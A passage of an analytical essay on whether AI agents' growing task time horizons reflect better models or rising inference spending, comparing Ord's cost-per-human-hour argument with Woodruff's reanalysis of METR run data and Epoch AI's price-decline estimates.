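A preview version of o3 probably went well past that point. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Toby Ord said the model wrote about as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one puzzle. Ord thought someone on an online job site would solve it for less than $5, and said a ten-year-old could do it in a couple of minutes.

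### Upward shifts and moves to the right

Greenblatt plots the time horizon against the agent's budget, on the same kind of chart that METR used for GPT-5, with log scales on both axes. Greenblatt expects an agent's curve to start roughly parallel to the straight human line and then level off.

The plot is easier to read with the cost ratio on the horizontal axis. If an agent spends the same share of the human wage on short and long tasks, its curve rises almost vertically at a low cost ratio. The curve bends to the right and flattens near the limit of the agent's ability.

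A better model shifts this curve upward, so an agent reaches a longer horizon at the same cost ratio. Higher spending moves the agent to the right along the same curve. A new model can also leave the left end where it was and mainly extend the right end, so its users gain only if they pay a larger share of the human wage.

Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 consisted mostly of upward shifts. One likely exception is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably let models make good use of far more compute relative to human cost. Greenblatt's plots use what he labels "fake data", so they illustrate the idea and his expectations but are not evidence of what happened.

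In fields where answers are easy to check, Greenblatt expects a long stretch of the curve where, as a rough example, eight times the inference compute doubles the horizon. Paying a human to do a task twice as long also costs twice as much, so each doubling multiplies the ratio of agent cost to human cost by four. An agent that starts at 2% of human cost reaches 100% after 2.8 doublings, when its horizon is about seven times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the trend takes about ten months to produce the same gain.

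Higher spending relative to wages could therefore explain a year of fast growth in horizons, but hardly the whole trend. Horizons have grown by a factor of tens of thousands since GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. At Greenblatt's exchange rate, spending relative to wages would have had to rise by a factor of billions to produce that growth on its own.

A reader of the post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. If they do, the cost ratio is rising, but this doesn't show how much of the longer horizon came from the extra spending. That depends on the shape of the curves.

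### Splitting a fourfold gain

Suppose model A has a one-hour horizon at a cost ratio of 2%. Its successor, model B, reaches three hours at 2% and four hours at 10%. Someone who tests A at 2% and B at 10% sees a fourfold gain.

At an equal cost ratio, B's horizon is three times A's. Raising B's cost ratio from 2% to 10% then multiplies it by 1.33, and 3 × 1.33 = 4. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each factor gets a share of the total:

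log 3 / log 4 = 79% from the better model

log 1.33 / log 4 = 21% from higher spending

This calculation changes the model first and the spending second. Raising the spending first, on A's curve, is equally legitimate. If A reaches 1.1 hours at 10%, spending accounts for a factor of 1.1, or 7% of the gain, and the better model for a factor of 3.64, or 93%.

The two answers differ because B gains more from the extra spending than A does. AISI found this pattern in its cyber tests, where newer models gained more from additional tokens. The gain should therefore be split into three parts. The better model contributes 79% at the old cost ratio, the extra spending would have contributed 7% even with the old model, and the remaining 14% required both.

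The result changes much more if the comparison holds dollars per task fixed. A's one-hour task costs $3 at a 2% ratio, while B's four-hour task costs $60 at 10%. Suppose B's horizon is 1.5 hours with a limit of $3 per task. Then the better model accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the gain, and the extra spending accounts for a factor of 2.67.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Curve used for the spending step | Better model | More spending |
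|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | B's | 79% | 21% |
| Cost ratio | A's | 93% | 7% |
| Dollars per task | B's | 29% | 71% |

The two models are the same in each row. The cost per task rose 20-fold, a factor of four from longer tasks and a factor of five from the higher cost ratio. Holding dollars fixed counts both factors as spending. That suits someone with $3 to spend, but it would also make a person look inefficient for charging more for a longer job. The cost ratio is better for judging whether agents are using up their cost advantage over people.

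Compute can still grow when the cost ratio is constant. If tokens cost half as much by the time B comes out, B can use twice as many for the same 2%, and some of its threefold gain may come from those extra tokens. Holding tokens fixed would remove this effect, but compute could still differ because a token takes more compute from a large model than from a small one. Anyone who divides a gain between the model and spending should say whether they hold the cost ratio, dollars or tokens fixed.

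#### What the measurement needs

The calculation requires runs of both models on the same tasks at more than one cost ratio. The cost should also come from tasks about as long as the horizon, because an average over the whole suite depends on how many short tasks it contains.

METR's recounted curves probably understate what agents could do with small budgets, which makes spending look more important than it is. If B could reach a time horizon of 3.5 hours at 2% when it planned for that budget, the share of the gain from spending would fall from 21% to 10%.

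Noise is also a problem, because the usual factor-of-two error in a horizon estimate could easily hide a factor of 1.33. Recounting the same runs helps when measuring the effect of spending, but not when comparing models.

The percentages also stop making sense when the curves cross, as o1's curve crosses those of its successors on METR's token chart. If B reached only 48 minutes at the low cost ratio and four hours at the high one, −16% of the gain would be attributed to the better model and 116% to spending. A chart of both curves would be more informative than either percentage.

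### Ord's case that the gains come from inference

Progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. For models without reasoning, the rate is 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models. But reasoning models differ from earlier ones in both their training and the number of tokens they write, so the timing is consistent with either better models or more spending.

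Ord tried to separate the two kinds of gain in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Developers create reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The developer pays for RL once, but longer answers add to the cost of every run. Ord wanted to know whether the benefit comes from the RL training itself or from the longer answers.

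The comparison needs a reasoning model and the model it started from. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that it started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. Both models' scores came from an Epoch AI dataset.

Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a log scale. The points lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Sonnet 3.6 was slightly below the line. Ord attributed the vertical gap between Sonnet 3.6 and the line, which is the gain at an equal number of tokens, to RL. He attributed the rest of the gain, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to inference scaling.

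| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH used about 30 times as many tokens, and those on GPQA used more than ten times as many. Ord notes that a straight line can't continue past 100%, but says that even with curved lines, the gain at equal tokens is much smaller than the rest of the gain.

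An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to RL training and half to extra inference. They measured the RL gain as the improvement that remained with Sonnet 3.7's reasoning switched off. Even in that setting, the model's answers were about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from extra tokens. Ord's method corrects for the longer answers.

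#### What the 82% means

Both models answered the same questions, so the extra tokens can't be due to longer tasks. The increase is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense as well as Ord's.

But Ord measured the effect of spending on the new model's curve, and the dataset has only one point for the old model. If Sonnet 3.6 would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, then measuring on the old model's curve would attribute all 34 points of the gain on MATH to training. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to make productive use of longer chains of thought. The 82% is therefore the share of the gain that users get only if they pay for longer answers, and training may have caused more than the other 18%.

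A 30-fold increase in spending can also leave an agent much cheaper than a human expert. If a question takes an expert ten minutes at $150 an hour, the answer costs $25. Raising the agent's cost from 1 cent to 30 cents takes it from 0.04% to 1.2% of that amount. A second 30-fold increase would bring the agent's cost to $9, which is still less than the expert's, but a third would bring it to $270.

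The essay covers a single pair of models from one company on exam questions, and it reports no time horizons. Ord says that comparing successive reasoning models is more important, but that outsiders can hardly do this because public models also differ in ways unrelated to RL. The result is decent evidence about how the first reasoning models got their gains, but weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

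#### The argument over what comes next

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns from more reinforcement learning (RL) with the returns from more inference. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raises the score about half as much, so RL needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference. Ord concludes that such increases in RL will soon be impractical and that most further gains will require much longer and costlier answers.

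Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the more efficient choice on tasks a model can already solve, and that RL lets models solve harder tasks largely by making longer outputs productive. But it gives several reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes depend on a few data points. In a separate study of RL at much smaller scale, one training method had more than twice the slope of another. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of its training costs.

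That objection seems right to me about the exact figure, but a user who wants the full benefit of RL still usually has to pay for more tokens.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said that an AI system that does human-level work for a dollar an hour would spread through the economy almost at once, while one that costs $10,000 an hour might at first change very little. He didn't expect such a high price to last, so how fast it fell would determine when most people could use the system.

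### Training changes what tokens can buy

More tokens help only if the model does something useful with them. RL can teach this, because a model that checks its work or tries a second approach gets more answers right, and training strengthens those habits. This training raises both the score at a fixed budget and the budget beyond which more tokens add little to the score.

*e3*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, shows that the type of training affects how much a model gains from a larger token budget. Most of the models it examined stopped improving beyond the token budget used in their training. *e3* then trained a model to explore within a single answer by generating an idea, verifying it, refining it and testing alternatives before committing to one. This model kept improving on longer budgets.

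*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Developers can trade one for the other, and using a tenth of the training compute requires roughly 25 times as much inference compute. The trade-off varies by task, since larger models gain more per token than smaller ones on hard, long tasks but less on easy ones. On long tasks, a bigger training run and a bigger token budget therefore tend to reinforce each other.

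A developer can also use spending on one model to improve the next, by running the first at great length, keeping its correct solutions and training the second to produce them more directly. The first model's gain came from spending, but in a later comparison at a fixed cost ratio, the same ability would appear as a gain from a better model.

#### Compute extrapolation

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by the research organisation Forethought in November, Tillman (2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a model's improvement when it uses more compute per task than it did in training. For example, a model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per problem in training has this property if it does better with a million tokens than with 100,000.

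A few unusually long training tasks would distort that definition, so Tillman sets the boundary, N, at a percentile. At least 99% of the training compute must go to tasks that each use no more than N. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves up to 20 times N has a ceiling of 20.
- The slope compares progress beyond N with the earlier trend. If f is the curve fitted below N, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the number p for which f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)] equals the actual performance.

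Suppose a model scores 50% with a compute budget of N, and each tenfold increase in compute up to N added ten points. At that rate, it would score 60% at ten times N. If it scores 55%, it has gained half the expected ten points, so its slope is 0.5.

Compute extrapolation could speed up progress because long practice attempts use so many tokens. A million attempts total 100 billion tokens at 100,000 tokens each, and 100 trillion at 100 million each. If a model extrapolates well, its developer can train it on short attempts and still sell the results of long ones or use them internally.

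Tillman believes that o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, barely extrapolated, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. The results in *e3* support the first belief. The public evidence for the second is indirect. AISI's newer models were still improving at 50 million tokens or more, as they would if they could extrapolate. But developers don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training, so outsiders can't tell whether 50 million tokens is far beyond that amount or well within it.

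Tillman expects high ceilings where a model can easily recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity curves fit this expectation, though extra tokens would help with an easily checked task on either side of N. Better memory handling and teams of agents could raise the ceiling further.

Extrapolation mostly increases the part of a gain that requires both a better model and more spending. The developer's training gives the model the ability, but the gain doesn't appear until someone pays for a run longer than any in training. An evaluator who bases the token budget on where the previous model's performance plateaued would miss the gain, which is why Tillman thinks extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities.

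### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

Falling prices may make an expensive gain affordable within a year. In the earlier example, model B needed a 10% cost ratio to reach four hours. If a later model reaches four hours at 2%, the extra hour would count as a gain from a better model in a comparison at 2%, even though B could already reach four hours at 10%. The faster prices fall, the sooner a gain that once required a higher cost ratio appears at a constant one.

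*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score at each point in time. It therefore includes the number of tokens a model needs as well as their price.

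The price in the report's best-known example fell much faster than the report's average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes about $0.30 a question for an early-2025 version of o3 to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and $0.0004 for GPT-5.6 Luna to do about as well in mid-2026. The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

Earlier estimates that looked only at token prices varied even more. Epoch AI once estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It later called this evidence less than ideal because token prices don't reflect how many tokens reasoning models write. Estimates of the decline in cost per correct answer are lower but still vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

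In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, and that December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell nearly ninefold in eight months, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to fivefold over a full year.

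#### Why buyers may not see the savings

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzes about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and reaches a very different result. Quality-adjusted token prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, roughly halving each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped.

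Much of the gap probably comes from which models each study counts. Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers offers from across the market. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months can save far more than the market average.

The table applies these rates to model B's four-hour task, assuming that human wages stay the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time for a cost ratio of 10% to reach 2% |
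|---|---|---|
| Roodman, cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 7.5 months |
| Epoch AI's rough figure | 5- to 10-fold | 8 to 12 months |
| Zhu, token price adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 2 years 2 months |
| Zhu, price per completed task | None | Never, at that rate |

The faster rates may not apply to long agent tasks because they come from exams and games, where small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well. Epoch AI warns that such models tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Leaked test questions are another source of error. When Zhu excluded benchmarks with signs of leaks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline shifted by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of its size.

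*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship model prices had no clear trend, because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average.

Time horizon charts mostly show flagship models at the time of their release. Costs read from such a chart therefore show how expensive each horizon was when a model first reached it, but not how quickly it became cheaper. The cost ratio can rise along the frontier even while the cost of every horizon already on the chart falls steeply.

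## Has the agent's cost per hour of human work risen with the horizon?

For the tasks that agents complete, cost has risen roughly in proportion to task length. As time horizons grew from minutes to hours, a typical success near the horizon still cost a few percent of the human wage. Pushing a single model to its longest achievable horizon costs much more. In December 2025, Toby Ord used those higher costs to argue that agents were losing their price advantage over people. A 2026 analysis of METR's run data reached the opposite conclusion.

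### Ord's case

Ord estimates that over the seven years of METR's chart, the leading models' parameter counts (how many numbers a model learns in training) grew 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If computation per task grows with the product of the two, it grew 400-million-fold, while the horizon grew only about 4,000-fold, from 2 seconds to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The price of computation would have had to fall about 100,000-fold, or fivefold a year, to keep the cost per hour of human work level. This estimate is crude, since many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Ord grants that researchers have found massive savings. But those savings could easily have been too small to offset the growth in computation, and hardly anyone had checked whether they were.

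Ord asked how the "hourly" cost of agents was changing. He defined it as the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the hours a human would need for that task. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, METR's trend shows what is possible at any price, which Ord calls the Formula 1 of AI performance.

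Ord first asked METR how much it had spent on each model. METR replied that the totals wouldn't answer the question, because it runs every model far enough to be sure that performance has levelled off. Sometimes it stops just past that point, and sometimes it spends many times what was needed. Ord therefore used the chart in METR's GPT-5 report, which shows the horizon each model reaches as the spending limit per task rises.

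#### Sweet spots and saturation points

Both axes of the chart have log scales, so all points with the same cost per human-hour lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines further to the left represent lower costs. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that still touches the model's curve. He called the point of contact the sweet spot, and it is where the model's cost per human-hour is lowest. Just below the sweet spot, a 10% larger budget extends the horizon by more than 10%, and just above it, by less than 10%.

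The sweet spot is where the average return per dollar peaks. The return on the next dollar starts to fall a little earlier, so Ord is slightly imprecise when he also describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in.

Ord also marked the start of each plateau, which he called the saturation point. He defined it as the point where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. He didn't use the end of each curve because METR ran some models much further into the plateau than others. At the saturation point, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and doubling the budget lengthens it by about 7%. Ord says the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

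The table gives the costs he read from the chart. The last column shows the spending limit, calculated by multiplying the cost per human-hour by the horizon.

| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Cost per human-hour | Limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 (from xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 | |
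| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | about $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

The models' horizons differ by a factor of about 15, but their sweet-spot costs differ by a factor of 100. Costs also rise steeply along each curve. GPT-5, for example, needs about 25 times the budget to reach a horizon less than three times as long. At its full horizon, o3 costs almost three times as much as the engineer and fails half the time.

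Ord then plotted cost per human-hour against horizon, once for the sweet spots and once for the saturation points. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per human-hour in both plots. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some models now cost nearly as much as people. He concluded that part of METR's trend came from an unsustainable rise in inference spending, and that practical use of agents would increasingly lag behind the trend.

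#### How firm the figures were

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than models from Anthropic and xAI. Based on its page, METR appears to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an expensive older model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower and warned against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. The highest figures in the table may therefore be too high, since they all belong to o3 and GPT-5.

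A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars and covers more models, offers a partial check. Ord found the same relationship between horizon and token use in this chart. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest was smaller, as one would expect if the prices used for the reasoning models in the dollar chart were too high. But tokens from different models differ in price, so this chart can't show how much the cost per human-hour rose.

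Ord listed other gaps. The chart covers few models, and the late jumps in some curves make them hard to read. He fitted no trend line, calculated no correlation and didn't plot cost against release date, which would answer his question most directly. He hoped METR would do this with its own data.

Epoch AI added that every model in the analysis was state of the art at release, so the figures don't show how quickly each horizon became cheaper afterwards. In its example, if prices fall tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Ord also expects prices to fall, but he is concerned about the wait. Suppose an employer will pay an agent at most $15 per human-hour, a tenth of a $150 hourly wage. Even if Ord's figures are accurate, the cost at GPT-5's two-hour horizon would fall from $120 to $15 per human-hour in 11 to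 16 months at Epoch AI's rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost for o3 would take 16 to 23 months to fall from $350 to $15.

### The run data

METR has since published data on individual runs, including token counts for most of them. Anders Woodruff used these counts to calculate costs directly in a 2026 analysis, published on the forum LessWrong and the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

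The data include one token count per run and don't separate tokens read from tokens written. Woodruff therefore multiplied each count by the simple average of the model's read and write prices on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, then divided the result by METR's figure for the human cost of the task to get a cost ratio. The estimated costs were reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks.

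For each model, Woodruff calculated the median ratio of agent cost to human cost on successful runs of tasks near the limit of its ability, between about 0.8 and 1.3 times its 50% horizon. For the frontier models of early 2026, the ratio was roughly 3%, or about $4.50 per hour of human work at an hourly wage of $150. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons rose from minutes to hours. By Greenblatt's definition, the rise in spending per task therefore came from longer tasks rather than from inference scaling.

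The result held when Woodruff used narrower and wider ranges of task length. It also held at the 80% horizon, where agents solve most tasks, so the successes are a less selective group. However, o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive at that horizon. Including failed runs raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but changed little for most other models.

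Woodruff also checked whether a few very expensive successes on long tasks were raising the horizons. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. This doesn't mean that agents are more efficient at long tasks, because they solve few of them, and probably the ones that happen to be cheap. But only successes raise a measured horizon, and the successes on long tasks were not costly compared with human work.

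### Affordable horizons

A low median could still hide a problem if many of the successes that hold up a horizon cost far more than the median. Woodruff tested this by counting a success only if the agent stayed under a set cost ratio. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which

p(pass) × p(affordable, given a pass) ≥ 50%

Woodruff fitted one logistic curve to the chance of passing and another to the share of passes that are affordable. A single curve wouldn't have worked, because the chance of passing falls with task length while the affordable share rises.

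Suppose a made-up agent has a four-hour horizon and b = 1, and 80% of its successes fall under the cap at every task length. To pass under the cap half the time, it needs a 62.5% chance of passing overall, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. It has that chance on tasks of 2 hours 24 minutes, so that is its affordable horizon. If only 60% of its successes fall under the cap, its affordable horizon drops to 48 minutes. If fewer than half do, it has no affordable horizon.

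The caps ranged from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost, or from $37.50 to $4.69 per hour of human work at a $150 hourly wage. For Claude Opus 4, even the tightest cap shortened the horizon only modestly. Across models since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, depending on the cap, and the horizon without a cap doubled at a similar rate. At 80% reliability, the affordable horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

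The gap between doubling times of 3.0 and 3.3 months is small, equivalent to 16-fold versus 12-fold growth over a year. If each new model had needed a larger share of the human wage to reach its horizon, the tight caps would have excluded more and more of its successes. The line for the 1/32 cap would have flattened while the line without a cap kept climbing.

Some models drop out under the tighter cost caps, so those trend lines have fewer points. Leaving these models out is reasonable because a buyer would skip them too, but a fit to the remaining models can't show how many frontier models have become unaffordable. The trend at 1/32 of human cost shows that cheap agents have improved about as fast as agents in general.

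### Why dividing the budget by the horizon overstates the cost

Woodruff's main objection is that Ord took the spending limit at which a model reaches a given horizon and divided it by that horizon. The limit is the most an agent may spend on any one task in the suite, while the fitted horizon depends on tasks of every length, including tasks much longer than the horizon.

A made-up agent shows how the error arises. Its runs always cost exactly $2 per human-hour. Its horizon without a limit is two hours, with b = 1, and the suite has equal numbers of tasks at 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. With a limit of $8, the agent can afford tasks of up to four hours, and every run on a longer task counts as a failure. Refitting the logistic curve at each limit gives these results:

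| Spending limit per task | Longest task within the limit | Fitted horizon | Limit divided by horizon | Actual cost per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 hour | 54 minutes | $2.20 | $2 |
| $4 | 2 hours | 1 hour 16 minutes | $3.20 | $2 |
| $8 | 4 hours | 1 hour 35 minutes | $5.00 | $2 |
| $16 | 8 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes | $8.70 | $2 |
| $32 | 16 hours | 2 hours | $16.00 | $2 |

The agent's curve flattens like those on METR's chart. By Ord's method, its hourly cost rises sevenfold, although the agent never costs more than $2 per hour of human work. The last doubling of the limit lets it succeed on 16-hour tasks. Those successes raise the fitted horizon by ten minutes, but the method divides the $32 they require by a horizon of two hours.

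The answer also depends on the test suite. If the longest tasks in this example took four hours, a limit of $8 would be enough for every success. Adding harder tasks to a suite can therefore raise the apparent cost of an agent that hasn't changed.

GPT-5's runs show the same pattern. As the cost limit rises, its horizon climbs from about 30 seconds to about 3.5 hours, which is its horizon on METR's updated data. Below $1, most of the growth comes from successes on tasks of up to 16 minutes. Above $10, it comes mainly from tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which lift the horizon from about two hours towards 3.5 hours. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 reaches a horizon of one to two hours only with a limit of at least $10, but its median cost on the tasks it solved of that length was $1.29.

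The successful runs that cost more than $10 were also cheap for the length of their tasks. A human paid $150 an hour would cost $600 for a four-hour task, so a $10 run costs less than 2% as much. Dividing the same $10 by a two-hour horizon, instead of by the task's four hours, makes the agent look twice as expensive relative to the human.

#### How much of the gap is due to the method?

Ord's chart put GPT-5 at a two-hour horizon with a limit of $240. Woodruff's calculation, which uses the same kind of recount, puts the limit at about $10. That 24-fold difference comes from the data. Woodruff used GPT-5's own price, and METR's updated estimate puts the plateau at 3.5 hours, so two hours is no longer on the flat part of the curve. The median cost is $1.29, a further eightfold drop that comes from the method. For GPT-5, then, the old prices and task data inflated Ord's figure more than the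 division did.

Woodruff repeated the division for a range of models, using the budget at which each reached 95% of its unrestricted horizon. The results ran from $5 to $59 per human-hour, or 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon. The overstatement is smaller for the made-up agent partly because its costs never vary. Real costs differ widely between tasks of the same length, so the budget has to cover the most expensive ones.

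The objection damages Ord's trend because the overstatement varies about sevenfold between models. If it were the same factor for every model, the trend would be intact. On Ord's chart, o3's $350 at its full horizon is 27 times Grok 4's $13 at the start of its plateau. A sevenfold distortion combined with a fourfold error in OpenAI's prices would be enough to produce that difference. The difference may still be real, but the chart isn't enough to establish that.

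Sweet spots are probably less distorted because they lie at smaller budgets, where the limit is closer to the actual cost of a task near the horizon. Woodruff suspects they have a milder form of the same problem. The 100-fold range in sweet-spot costs is therefore Ord's stronger evidence, but it still relies on the doubtful price for o3 and on a handful of models from 2025 and earlier.

### Weak points in the reanalysis

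#### Cheap successes

Woodruff's 3% is the median cost of successful runs, and agents may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at its horizon and solves five, at costs of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% of the human wage for a task. The median is 3%. But to solve half the tasks, the employer must allow up to 8% for each, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be cheap. If every failed run uses the full 8%, the ten runs cost a total of 59% of the human wage for one task, or about 12% per success.

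At 12%, the agent is still far cheaper than a person, excluding the cost of checking its work, but its cost is four times the headline figure. The true multiple depends on how long failed runs last. Woodruff accepts that selection could make the absolute level misleading and relies on the trend instead. The affordable horizon handles selection better because it counts every failure, and every success that exceeds the cap, against the agent.

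#### METR's own limits

Successful runs also had to fit within METR's token limits. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, the 32 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would cost $160. A success on a one-hour task could cost more than the human wage. A 16-hour task would cost $2,400 in wages, so a success could cost at most 7% of that. The token limit alone would tend to make the cost ratio fall with task length, as Woodruff found, and make long successes look more affordable.

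The limits are a smaller problem for Woodruff's conclusion about the trend. METR measured its horizons under the same limits, so a costly success that a limit prevented couldn't have raised the trend either. The limits do matter for estimating what the unsolved tasks would cost. METR found little benefit beyond 5 million tokens for models up to November 2025, but AISI's cyber results suggest that newer models could solve more with larger budgets.

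#### Prices

Averaging the prices of tokens read and written can also distort the comparison between models. OpenRouter charged $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Woodruff priced every token at $18 per million. If a model read nearly all of its tokens, this would overstate its cost about threefold, and by more if repeated text was discounted. If it wrote nearly all of them, the true cost would be about 1.7 times the estimate. Reasoning models write more than their predecessors did, and a shift from nearly all reading to nearly all writing could have raised the cost per token almost fivefold without changing the estimate.

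OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also twice what Anthropic charged directly. Overpricing an older model makes later ones look cheaper, which would flatten the trend. For o1-preview and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Woodruff had to use their successors' prices.

List prices are the right figure for an employer because they are what a customer pays, but they can differ from the cost of the computation. If companies took smaller margins on newer models, computation per hour of human work could have grown while the cost ratio stayed flat. Customers wouldn't notice until the companies raised their prices.

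#### Scaffolds

Woodruff found no data that held the scaffold fixed, but argues that scaffolds would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend. Scaffolds might also push costs in the other direction. METR set up its agents to finish tasks, with little attention to keeping costs down, so some successes probably cost more than necessary.

These errors in prices, scaffolds and task times could plausibly conceal a doubling or tripling of the cost ratio, but they are much less likely to conceal an increase large enough to make agents unaffordable. If the cost per human-hour had risen in proportion to the horizon, a 60-fold rise in horizons, say from five minutes to five hours, would have raised the ratio from 3% to 180%.

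The analysis also predates models that can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, so it is unclear whether successes on tasks that long still cost 3%.

### Ord's replies

Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis. His later statements about his findings are more cautious than the essay, which called the evidence moderate. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described his result as weak evidence of a noisy trend and said it was hard to draw many conclusions from it. He told another reader that the chart, which covers only part of METR's data, was enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

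Ord also agreed with Ryan Greenblatt that METR's curves don't show the best an agent could do at each budget. But he pointed out that a newer model can cost more per hour of human work at its saturation point even if it does better than its predecessor at every budget.

An example shows why that needn't be bad news for a buyer. Suppose an old model reaches one hour at $10 and then levels off. A new one reaches one hour at $5, two hours at $20 and four hours at $100, where it levels off. The cost per human-hour at saturation has risen from $10 to $25, although the new model does at least as well at any price. It has merely added long tasks that the old model couldn't do for any amount of money. (Its sweet-spot cost can't have risen, because the sweet spot is the lowest cost per human-hour anywhere on the curve.)

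AISI found that larger token budgets lengthen cyber horizons. Commenting on this finding in July 2026, Ord said that a horizon ten times as long had taken much more than ten times the tokens. The published figures support this, since a 20-fold larger budget multiplied the 80% horizon by only six or seven. At that rate, a tenfold longer horizon would take roughly 35 to 50 times as many tokens.

In the same study, however, a task ten times as long took only 5 to 10 times as many tokens, based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. The two results are compatible because token use grows roughly in proportion to task length when the agent can do the task, while extending one model's horizon also means budgeting for longer runs on tasks closer to the limit of its ability. Those tasks usually become routine for a better model. AISI's figures therefore support Ord on the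 returns to spending more on a given model, but don't show that successive models cost more per human-hour.

Ord still expects costs to matter. He told a reader that METR's horizons might well keep rising partly because of higher inference spending, since a benchmark that doesn't measure cost wouldn't show the problem. He expected an appreciable slowdown to start in 2027 rather than 2026.

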